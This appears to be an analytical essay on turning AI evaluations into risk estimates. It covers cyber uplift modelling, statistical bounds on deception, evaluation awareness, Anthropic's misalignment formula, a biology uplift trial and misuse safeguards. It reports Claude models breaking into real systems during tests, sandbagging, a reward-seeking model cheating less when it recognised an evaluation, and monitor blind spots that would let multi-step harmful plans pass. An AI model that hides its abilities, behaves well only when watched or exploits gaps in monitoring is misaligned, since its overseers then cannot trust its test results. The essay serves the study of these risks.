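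Murray and colleagues also have to convert a model's overall score into the hardest task it can reliably solve, because the experts' estimates depend on that task. This conversion can be crude. BountyBench has no measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank the tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

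### How experts estimate uplift

The fifth step is to estimate how much models of different capability would raise each factor above its baseline. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, learn what the others think and then revise their estimates. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

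The study used a version of the Delphi method called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. The group then discusses its disagreements in a workshop, which experienced forecasters facilitated in this study, and each expert gives a final estimate. The experts don't have to agree, because the researchers combine their estimates mathematically. For every factor and capability level, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. Letting experts set their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

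This process is slow because each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of the scenario's ten factors at each of five capability levels. Murray and colleagues say that one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. The full set of scenarios needed thousands of estimates, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and prompted it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

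The final step combines all the factors using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values at random. The factors form a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which quantities depend on which others. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, because someone who expects AI to help with one step may expect it to help with others too.

### What the cyber study found

The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. None of the four factors consistently contributed the most to the increase. The number of attempts per attacker never did, because the language model predicted that more attempts would raise the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure.

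In the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The language model reasoned that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But it also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as dollars, Murray and colleagues used this formula:

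average = (lowest possible value + 4 × best guess + highest possible value) / 6

A baseline range of 1 to 25 with a best guess of 4 has an average of 7, while a range of 3 to 5 with the same best guess has an average of 4. The apparent fall in risk therefore comes partly from how the language model set its ranges.

In the ransomware scenario, nine human experts gave estimates that can be compared with the language model's. Their probabilities were within 6% of the model's on average and never more than 15% apart. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the model's estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the model's. If the model's estimates are similarly low in the other eight scenarios, the risk totals for those scenarios are too low, which the researchers accept is possible.

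The intervals were also wide. The human experts' distribution had such a long upper tail that its average was higher than three quarters of the simulated results. The experts were less certain about more capable hypothetical models, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen attackers use such models.

### From a benchmark result to annual harm

This example shows how the multiplication works. The baseline chances for its three steps come from the small-company ransomware scenario, and all other figures are invented.

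A new model solves half of the 40 exercises in a benchmark, so analysts treat it as able to solve the 20 easiest. Experts have already estimated how much a model at that level would help attackers. Their best guess is that it would raise the chance of getting into the network from 60% to 75%, of running malicious code from 50% to 60%, and of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 80%. For brevity, an attack that completes these three steps counts as a success here. The probability of success rises from 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 21% to 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 36%.

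| Input | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, plausible range | Annual harm if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 100–200 | $324 million to $648 million |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 10–30 | $259 million to $778 million |
| Chance of success | 21% | 36% | 25–50% | $270 million to $540 million |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 to $2 million | $130 million to $1.3 billion |

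Without AI, expected harm is 100 × 10 × 0.21 × $500,000, or $105 million a year. With AI, the best guesses give 120 × 15 × 0.36 × $600,000, or about $389 million. The total is 3.7 times as high, even though none of the four inputs has doubled.

A simulation can use the whole plausible range of each input, not just the best guess. Suppose each range covers the middle 90% of a log-normal distribution (a skewed curve that allows a few very large values) and the inputs vary independently. Annual harm then falls between about $140 million and $2.1 billion in 90% of draws, and the average is about $770 million. This average is twice the result of multiplying the best guesses, because the ranges stretch further above the best guesses than below them.

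Damage per success accounts for about 70% of the variance in the risk estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale, while the chance of success accounts for about 6%. A hacking benchmark mainly helps estimate the chance of success, and even a perfect test of that would only reduce the ratio between the top and bottom of the 90% range from about 15 to about 14. In this example, the developer would learn far more from data on what ransomware attacks cost their victims.

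In the real study, Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total risk. But their human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't go above 100%.

### Have the estimates matched outcomes?

Nobody yet knows how accurately benchmark scores can be turned into estimates of risk, because there is too little data on harm that AI has demonstrably caused. Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether their estimates are consistent with one another and whether experts find them plausible.

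In one experiment, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 baseline probabilities to review, after changing three of them and rewriting the reasons to match. They raised the estimated chance of running malicious code, for instance, from 50% to 85%. The expert suggested 60%, and he also leaned towards the original figures in the other two cases. The researchers conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyber risk. One reviewer is weak evidence for that, especially since he had been warned that the scenario might contain false values. The published log covers only the three altered estimates, so it doesn't show how he reacted to the unaltered ones. Agreement between two people also doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, because they can share the same mistaken belief about how often attacks succeed.

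The Delphi study offers some indirect evidence on calibration, which is how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. An expert who is far from the group's average has some reason to be less certain and give a wider range. Murray and colleagues checked whether the nine experts did this. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert gave a figure for a world with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the group was right.

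The researchers have proposed better tests, such as registering predictions before uplift studies, which measure how people perform a task with and without AI, and then comparing those predictions with the results. They also identify a prediction that security companies could check. One scenario implies that double-extortion attacks, in which criminals both encrypt and steal data, will increase substantially once AI models saturate BountyBench. If no increase appears, that would count against the risk model. But an increase could have other causes, since AI capabilities, defences and criminals' habits all change at the same time.

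### Test tasks and real attacks

The pilot's two groups disagreed about what Murray and colleagues call the inference gap, the distance between what a test measures and what happens in the real world. The researchers argue that more capture-the-flag exercises wouldn't narrow it, because the experts had enough test results but disagreed about what those results meant. They recommend evaluations closer to real attacks, especially uplift studies.

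The larger study has the same problem, and it is worst for steps that have little to do with hacking. There was no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), so Murray and colleagues had to rely on technical tasks there too. Many experts found it hard to estimate from the benchmark how AI would change the chance that a victim pays the ransom. Some pointed out that a model could be trained to program very well without becoming a better negotiator. A percentage for this step is mostly an opinion about how closely different skills are linked in AI models, so a more accurate benchmark score would do little to improve it.

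The researchers reply that direct measurement is expensive and sometimes impossible. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which state spies attack a weapons manufacturer with and without AI. An uplift study also covers only existing models, whereas experts can estimate the effect of a stronger model before it is trained, which is an advantage for its developer.

The advantage is lost when models saturate the benchmark. The study's highest capability level is a model that can do the hardest tasks the experts considered. A model that barely reaches this level gets the same risk estimate as one that is far more capable, so the estimate becomes a lower limit at best. The researchers chose benchmarks that were not saturated, but Cybench scores had already risen from around 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they treated as the state of the art in October 2025. Claude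 Mythos Preview's results at AISI six months later suggest that this choice was quickly out of date. To keep the estimates current, the researchers would need harder benchmarks and another round of expert estimates for each one.

### What the scenarios omit

Some of the omissions make the estimates too high. The scenarios assume that attackers have full access to the model's capabilities, so they leave out safeguards, which are often a large part of a developer's safety argument. They also leave out improvements in defence. Murray and colleagues reply that determined attackers can get around the safeguards on most models, and that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Both are reasonable working assumptions, but a developer who wants the estimate to reflect its safeguards would have to add the probability that attackers get past them as another factor, and find evidence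 for it.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. The scenarios mostly describe attacks that have happened before, so they can't cover novel attacks, which the cyber template had no test for either. The researchers argue that novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Such attacks may be rare, but they could also be the most damaging.

Rare attacks that cause extreme losses are a related problem. The simulation describes uncertainty about average annual harm, and the researchers say that experts find it hard to allow for extreme losses when they estimate an average. They recommend modelling such losses separately. The developer of Model M would also need to do this, because its threshold is a yearly probability, not an average. The nine narrow scenarios also don't cover all cyber risk, so filling in the cyber row of the table from them alone would understate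 that risk.

The method's most awkward omission is that it takes the benchmark score as an accurate measure of what the model can do. Testers may fail to draw out the model's full ability, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would lower the risk estimates in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty, if included, would outweigh every other source of uncertainty in their risk model. The cyber estimate therefore depends partly on deception, a risk for which most developers give no number. The two risks remain linked even when a developer reports a number for cyber risk and separately rates deception "low".

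### The case for a rough explicit model

Murray and colleagues know that their numbers are rough. They argue for publishing them because a decision-maker who has only a capability score still needs some view of how capability leads to harm, and a written view is easier to criticize. The claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is compatible with almost any outcome. But if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay flat, something in the model is wrong, and Murray and colleagues can check each factor for the error.

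An explicit risk estimate can also be compared with a threshold. US aviation guidance, for example, requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI developer with only a benchmark score can't check a model against a limit like that. The researchers hope that estimates of harm will eventually help regulators set limits for AI and help developers see where a safeguard would reduce the risk most.

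The argument is a convincing reason to build such models, but a weaker reason to rely on their results. The pilot supports building them, because without numbers both groups could have said that AI "helps" malware developers, and nobody would have known that one group meant 33% and the other nearly 60%. But some of the benefit comes from breaking an attack into steps, which Murray and colleagues say is valuable even without numbers. They also hope to use the method for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, and loss of control has no comparable baseline without AI.

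Despite their warning about the exact numbers, Murray and colleagues think the results can already help people compare risks and see whether they are rising or falling. Both uses need some care, since the estimated fall in espionage risk came partly from the width of the language model's ranges. The researchers could trace the fall to those ranges because the risk model is explicit, which they couldn't have done with a verbal rating.

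## Why are deception and large-scale misuse harder to quantify?

The cyber estimates began with records of past attacks, and experts then used test results to judge how much AI adds to the risk. Both steps work less well for the other two hazards in the Model M table. Attacks with biological weapons, the main example of large-scale misuse here, are so rare that there are hardly any records to start from, though more data would help. Developers can run thousands of tests for deception, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so more tests of the same kind may add almost no information.

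### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose that testers give a model 3,000 tasks in which it could deceive its users, and it never does. The true rate of deception could still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a clean result unlikely. If the model deceives users in a proportion p of tasks, the chance of no deception in n independent tasks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

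p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 tasks without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such test series would include at least one failure.

The bound applies to a single task, while a risk threshold usually applies to a year. Suppose people give Model M 10 million tasks a year, and any act of deception would cause the defined level of harm. To keep the annual chance of harm below 1 in 1,000, the rate of deception would have to be below 1 in 10 billion tasks, which would take 30 billion clean tests to show. In practice, only a tiny share of deceptive acts would cause that much harm, so the rate wouldn't have to be so low. But the developer would then have to estimate that share, and the 3,000 tests don't help with that.

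The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that the model is as likely to fail in a test as in real use, and that testers notice every failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how two of these assumptions can be false. It covers the three break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed first and the January incident that its first search missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

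Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is an average rate of about 1 in 120 million, but the incidents were clustered, so the average is a poor guide to the chance that a model will break into a real system in any particular setting. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, where the models were connected to the internet by mistake. In most of the other transcripts, the model presumably had no opportunity to break into a real system. And if a search catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

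### How evaluation awareness weakens the bound

Evaluation awareness undermines the assumption that a model is as likely to fail in a test as in real use. Suppose a model recognizes a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests give any information about real use, so the upper bound becomes 3/(n × (1 − a)). For 3,000 clean tests, this gives:

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Tests that still count | Upper bound on the rate in real use |
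|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9% | 2,730 | 1 in 910 |
| 90% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 100% | 0 | None |

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also break the other two assumptions. If all 3,000 tests share a feature that reveals that they are tests, they are closer to one test than to 3,000 independent ones. The model may also try to pass by hiding its failures from the graders.

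To use the table, a developer needs to know how many tests its model recognizes. The easiest measure is how often the model mentions being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 did this in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. That figure is a minimum, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. If 9% were the full share, the bound would hardly change.

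*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models read transcripts and estimated the probability that each one came from a test. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave an average probability above 83% on a subset of the benchmarks. The paper also reports how often a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, where guessing would score 0.5. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

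That 83% does not belong in the left-hand column of the table, because a model that can spot a test when asked to look for one may not notice one in the middle of a task, and may not change its behaviour if it does. The result also depends on which model does the judging. On GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to discount explicit signs of a test and focus on the underlying task, while the Claude and Gemini models more often treated those signs as decisive.

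Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) repeats a warning that a probe may detect a prompt's format instead, and recommends combining several measures. It also cites evidence that, within families of open-weight models, larger models are better at recognizing tests. It describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Declining seems better than publishing a failure rate nobody could interpret.

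There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. thezvi describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any means. In a test called ImpossibleCode, this model cheated significantly less when the testers presented the task as an evaluation of cheating, and it often reasoned that the evaluation called for honest behaviour. Before that training, the model cheated about as often whether or not the task was presented this way, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but not that ordinary models have it.

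Awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that training against scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) reduced covert behaviour in tests but made models more aware of their situation. A test measures only the product (1 − a) × p, so if the measured rate falls from 2% to 1%, the result alone doesn't show whether the model became half as deceptive or learned to recognize half of the tests.

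A model could also behave worse in a test than in a job it took to be real. In the four break-ins, Claude's instructions described the task as a simulation without internet access, and a model that believes this has less reason to hold back.

### Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk

On the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk". The misalignment section of the August 2026 report does look like a calculation. Its measure of risk is the catastrophic harm that Anthropic should expect from misalignment in its models, after subtracting what safeguards prevent. As thezvi sets out, the main part of this risk is a sum:

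covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Each term in the sum is a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing, while context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for both to miss. Anthropic counts unknown kinds of misalignment only if they are severe enough to contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model escaping onto outside computers or poisoning its successors' training data. It argues that these eight routes are sufficient, and it addresses deliberately engineered misalignment separately.

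Anthropic fills in the formula as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No separate rating | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate rating | "Low" | "Likely" |

All of these entries are judgements. None of the eight main claims in the section, or the subclaims under them, contains a number. Measurements, such as tests of whether a model can reason without revealing it in writing, are used as evidence for the ratings. This is a verbal argument arranged as a formula, and it would be misleading to call it a quantitative risk model because nobody can multiply the factors or add up the rows.

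thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition, and doubts that it is useful because nobody knows how to measure its terms. Like the explicit cyber model, though, it lets critics see which factor they disagree with. thezvi himself objects to the "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists and is still unknown, then Anthropic's tests and monitoring have already missed it, so why expect the safeguards to catch the harm? The objection is about conditional probability. The third factor has to describe how well safeguards work in a world where detection has failed, which may be much worse than how well they work in general. Anthropic's choice of "somewhat likely", where it uses "likely" in the other rows, makes some allowance for this, but without numbers it's impossible to tell whether the allowance is large enough.

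Anthropic bases its overall judgment that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each suggest "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how it trained the current models each suggest "somewhat unlikely". These lines of evidence aren't fully independent, so combining them supports "very unlikely" less strongly than if they were. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic considers such capabilities unlikely, but its evidence comes largely from tests, and a model's awareness of being tested could distort the results.

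Anthropic thinks evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests, although it lists as a limitation that the model may be more aware of being tested than Anthropic believes. thezvi replies that this awareness would undermine the tests far more if the model were dangerously misaligned. This seems to me the strongest point in the exchange.

A more deceptive model has more reason to check whether it is being tested, so the models that deceive most may also recognize the largest share of tests. He also points out that a model with context-dependent misalignment could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Ordinary tests would not reveal that kind of misalignment, and Anthropic is less confident about it.

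### What the biology trial measured

For biological weapons, researchers can measure what people achieve with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. One group could use large language models, while the other had the internet without them. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that simulate reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The investigators registered their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were very small or short.

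A slightly smaller share of participants completed the core sequence of tasks in the group with AI (5.2%) than in the other group (6.6%). Those percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference. With so few successes, a trial of this size would probably not detect even a true doubling of the completion rate.

After seeing the results, the researchers also pooled data across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that they gave no help, and it doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

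### Why uplift is not yet risk

Even a precise measurement of uplift would leave most of the risk unknown. A simple version of the calculation is:

extra annual risk ≈ attempts per year × chance of success without AI × (uplift − 1) × share of attempts that get past the safeguards

Suppose the uplift for a whole attack is 1.4, and assume for now that every attempt gets past the safeguards. If ten groups try each year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI, then AI adds 4 in 1,000 to the annual risk, which is four times Model M's threshold for all three hazards combined. If one group tries each year and its chance without AI is 1 in 100,000, AI adds 4 in a million, which is 1/250 of the threshold. These inputs are invented, but the trial gives no reason to prefer either set.

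The number of attempts is hard to estimate because would-be attackers hide their plans, and because some people might try only once AI made success seem possible. Developers do see some misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure uplift in the speed, scale and depth of what the attackers did. These cases are valuable because the attackers were real and their intent was clear. But Anthropic can only report the cases it found, so the total number of attempts remains unknown. Anthropic also has to judge what the same people would have done without AI, since nobody can observe that.

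Safeguards can change a model's risk without changing its abilities. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 does not have the same restrictions. An uplift study of Mythos 5 would overstate the risk from Fable 5 unless Fable 5's safeguards failed.

The rule of three can help estimate how often a misuse filter fails. If the filter stops all 3,000 independent and representative attack prompts in a test, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 per prompt. But attackers can keep trying, and at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so their attempts are probably not independent.

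*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses persistent attackers through the example of a hypothetical developer. The developer hires people to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. It enters the result into an uplift model to estimate how much the extra effort would discourage misuse. The developer repeats this process during deployment, so that a newly discovered way around the safeguards raises the risk estimate and prompts a response.

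As an invented example, suppose 20 people a year would attempt an attack with an unprotected model, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If safeguards require so much effort that only five persist, and their chances stay the same, the annual risk of a successful attack falls from about 2% to 0.5%. Developers can measure the required effort through testing, and the safety case makes good use of that measurement. But its risk estimate also depends on how many people would start and how many would give up, which must come from other evidence or expert judgement.

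The risk also depends on whether the safeguards are running. The Next Web reports that filters were off for Anthropic's contractor chats. Those filters had been missing from that traffic since Anthropic first deployed them. If a filter fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts but covers only 98% of traffic, and dangerous prompts are spread evenly, about 2.1% of them get through, or 21 times the rate found in testing. Checking the filter's coverage would improve that estimate, while testing the filter more thoroughly would barely help.

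### Can a developer still bound these risks?

Misuse is hard to quantify mainly because data are scarce, so a developer can start with a pessimistic bound and tighten it as evidence comes in. Suppose nobody had carried out an attack of the defined size in 60 years. Treating each year as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5% a year. Multiplying this by 2.62, the top of the trial's interval, gives about 13%. This bound is crude because the years before AI may be a poor guide and the trial covered only some of the steps needed for an attack. The bound is also 130 times Model M's threshold, so history alone could not justify a release.

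Better evidence could bring the figure down. Larger trials would narrow the estimated range of uplift, and tests of safeguards could show that few attackers get useful help. Attackers will adapt, but testers can imitate this by adapting too. Sandbagging is probably less of a concern in a trial where novices ask for help over many ordinary conversations than in a benchmark with an obvious format.

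For deception, more tests help only if the model can't distinguish them from real use. One option is to change the model's internal activity during testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who found that this can reduce test-aware behaviour and make a model's outputs more like those in deployment. If the method removed awareness completely, all 3,000 tests would count as evidence again. But testers would need a reliable way to confirm that the awareness was gone, and the available measures of it are uncertain.

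Another option is to search records of real use, where there is no test for the model to recognize. If a search that catches half of all cases found no deception in 10 million independent conversations, the upper bound on the rate of deception would be about 1 in 1.7 million conversations, far tighter than any bound from 3,000 tests. But it is hard to establish that the search catches half, because the most skilful deception is also the most likely to escape it. Ordinary conversations also include few of the high-stakes situations in which deception would do the most damage.

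A developer's alternative argument, that its model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe through deception, is getting weaker. Bowman (2025) says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. He also says that the usual division of a safety argument into capability, alignment and control doesn't work well for current models.

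A narrower argument may be stronger. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report found strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to act reliably over a long period without detection, but less against harm from one-off actions. If a harmful plan needs 50 separate acts and monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each one, the plan has about a 0.5% chance of going unnoticed, compared with 90% for a single act. But if monitoring had a blind spot that covered all 50 acts, the whole plan would go unnoticed.

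## Do decision-makers give too much weight to the risks that have numbers?

A board deciding whether to release Model M would see "1 to 4 in 10,000 a year" for cyber misuse and "low" for both deception and large-scale misuse. It can compare only the first entry directly with the developer's threshold of 1 in 1,000. Psychologists have found that people can make different choices when the same information is given in words rather than numbers.

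### The experiments on quantification fixation

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In most of the experiments, people chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to show as a number, and showed the other in words, icons or a bar graph. People tended to favour the option that was better on the numerical attribute, which the researchers call quantification fixation. By their count, 20 of the experiments show this tendency, and the other one tested a possible explanation.

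In the hotel experiment, 1,000 people chose between a three-star hotel at $100 a night and a five-star hotel at $400. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of stars. Everyone knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from one to five, so they could work out what the symbols meant. When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% of people chose the five-star hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers.

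Other choices showed the same pattern:

| Choice | Option | Share choosing it when its strong point was the number | Share choosing it when its weak point was the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Higher rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | Better management grade, worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference location | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
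| Promotion | Likelier to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Hiring, with real pay | Better at maths, worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity, in person | Better finances, weaker culture | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity, national sample | Better finances, weaker culture | 56.0% | 25.9% |
| Used car | Better condition, less safe | 62.8% | 23.6% |

The used-car result comes from *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*, which covers 13 of the experiments.

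The promotion experiment is the most useful for safety cases because it has a baseline. Its 2,000 participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing through the company and a 70% chance of staying, while the other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Participants who saw words also saw what the words meant, for example that "likely" meant 70%. When both attributes were numerical, 27.9% chose the engineer who was more likely to advance. When both were verbal, 32.7% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the share rose to 44.2% when only the chance of advancing was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the chance of staying was.

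In this experiment, all-numerical and all-verbal descriptions led to similar choices, but mixing the two formats, as a partly quantified safety case does, distorted those choices.

In the hiring experiment, participants hired another online worker and earned five cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and a game about judging angles, and the maths score was the better guide to trivia performance. Participants earned 28 cents on average when only the maths score was given as a number, and 26 cents when only the angles score was. Quantification fixation therefore helped people when the more informative score was the one given as a number. Developers put numbers on the risks they can measure, and there is no particular reason to expect those risks to matter most.

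The charity experiments also involved real money, since the researchers donated a dollar to the charity each participant chose. They tried to repeat the result outside the laboratory with Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to vote on a $1,000 donation. They hoped for 1,000 voters but got 236. The gap, 48.3% against 35.6%, was similar to the one in the laboratory, but with so few voters it could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

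### Why numbers seem to count for more

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and how easy it feels, to judge the difference between two values. Comparing "almost certain" with "very good chance" takes an extra step that comparing 95 with 80 does not, even when the phrases are defined on the page.

The idea builds on research into evaluability, meaning how well a person can tell whether a value is good or bad. A benchmark score of 73% means little to someone who doesn't know how other models did. Earlier work found that evaluability depends on whether people see the options side by side, how much they know about the range of possible values, and whether they have an innate sense of the scale, as they do with temperature. Chang and colleagues tried to hold all three constant and still found the effect, so they propose comparison fluency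 as a fourth influence.

To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two plans for a park, one with more benefit to the community and one that was more efficient. Some people saw simple scores (75/100 and 25/100), while others saw the same proportions as awkward fractions (51/68 and 23/92). With simple scores, 84.1% chose the more beneficial plan when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With awkward fractions, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the effect disappeared and reversed slightly. But in a second version with different scores, most of the effect remained, with awkward fractions reducing the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 25. Ease of comparison is probably part of the explanation.

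The national charity experiment also measured subjective numeracy, or how comfortable people say they are with numbers. Each extra point on a six-point scale widened the gap by about 10 percentage points, whereas scores on a short maths test made no clear difference. This is slightly worrying for AI companies, whose safety boards presumably include many people who are comfortable with numbers. It is weak evidence about experts, though, because the participants were members of the public who answered an average of 1.25 of the test's four questions correctly.

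Another possible explanation is that people assume something matters more if someone has measured it. To test this, the researchers showed 500 people a restaurant listing with the values left blank and asked whether cost or distance mattered more. When the listing was set up to give cost in dollars, 72.4% chose cost. When it was set up to give cost in symbols and distance in minutes, 76.4% did. Giving cost as a number therefore didn't make it seem more important.

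That test is convincing for restaurants, where people already know what they care about, but less so for AI risk. A board member who is unsure how dangerous deception is might infer from a detailed cyber estimate that the developer considers cyberattacks the greater danger, when the developer may only have found them easier to measure.

The supplementary experiments also suggest that some obvious remedies don't work:

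- Replacing an exact number with a range, such as $25–$45 for a meal, did not weaken the effect. The range for Model M's cyber risk could therefore have as much pull as a single figure.
- The effect persisted when people had to spend at least ten seconds looking at the options before they could choose.
- Some participants had to compare the gap between two numbers with the gap between two bars before choosing. Most (77.6%) correctly said that the gaps were equal, but having to make the comparison did not weaken the effect either.

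Chang and colleagues have not tested whether people simply trust numbers more than words or pictures, but they suggest this for further research. Trust could matter a great deal in a safety case, where a number often looks like the result of a careful study even when it is an expert's guess.

### How solid is the finding?

No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments yet. Katy Milkman, who co-wrote the study, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision Making* that she has accepted the finding after roughly two dozen studies, all by her own team. She also limited the claim to a culture where people are used to seeing numeric scores for everything from restaurants to newborn babies.

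Effects in this field often shrink when other researchers try to replicate them. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared studies from across the social and behavioural sciences with later replications and found that the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Quantification fixation may hold up better, since it appeared in large, preregistered studies with many different choices. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a safety board's judgement shifts by 15 or 20 percentage points because most of these participants' choices did.

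### When stories outweigh statistics

Older research suggests that people have the opposite bias and neglect numbers. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let people donate part of the $5 they had just earned. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced the average gift to $1.43.

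The two findings are compatible because Chang and colleagues compared numbers with words such as "an excellent sustainability score", which are not much more moving than numbers, while the charity study compared statistics with a named child. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (2020), a meta-analysis, Freling and colleagues found that stories have the advantage over statistics when people are emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat or a danger to their own health.

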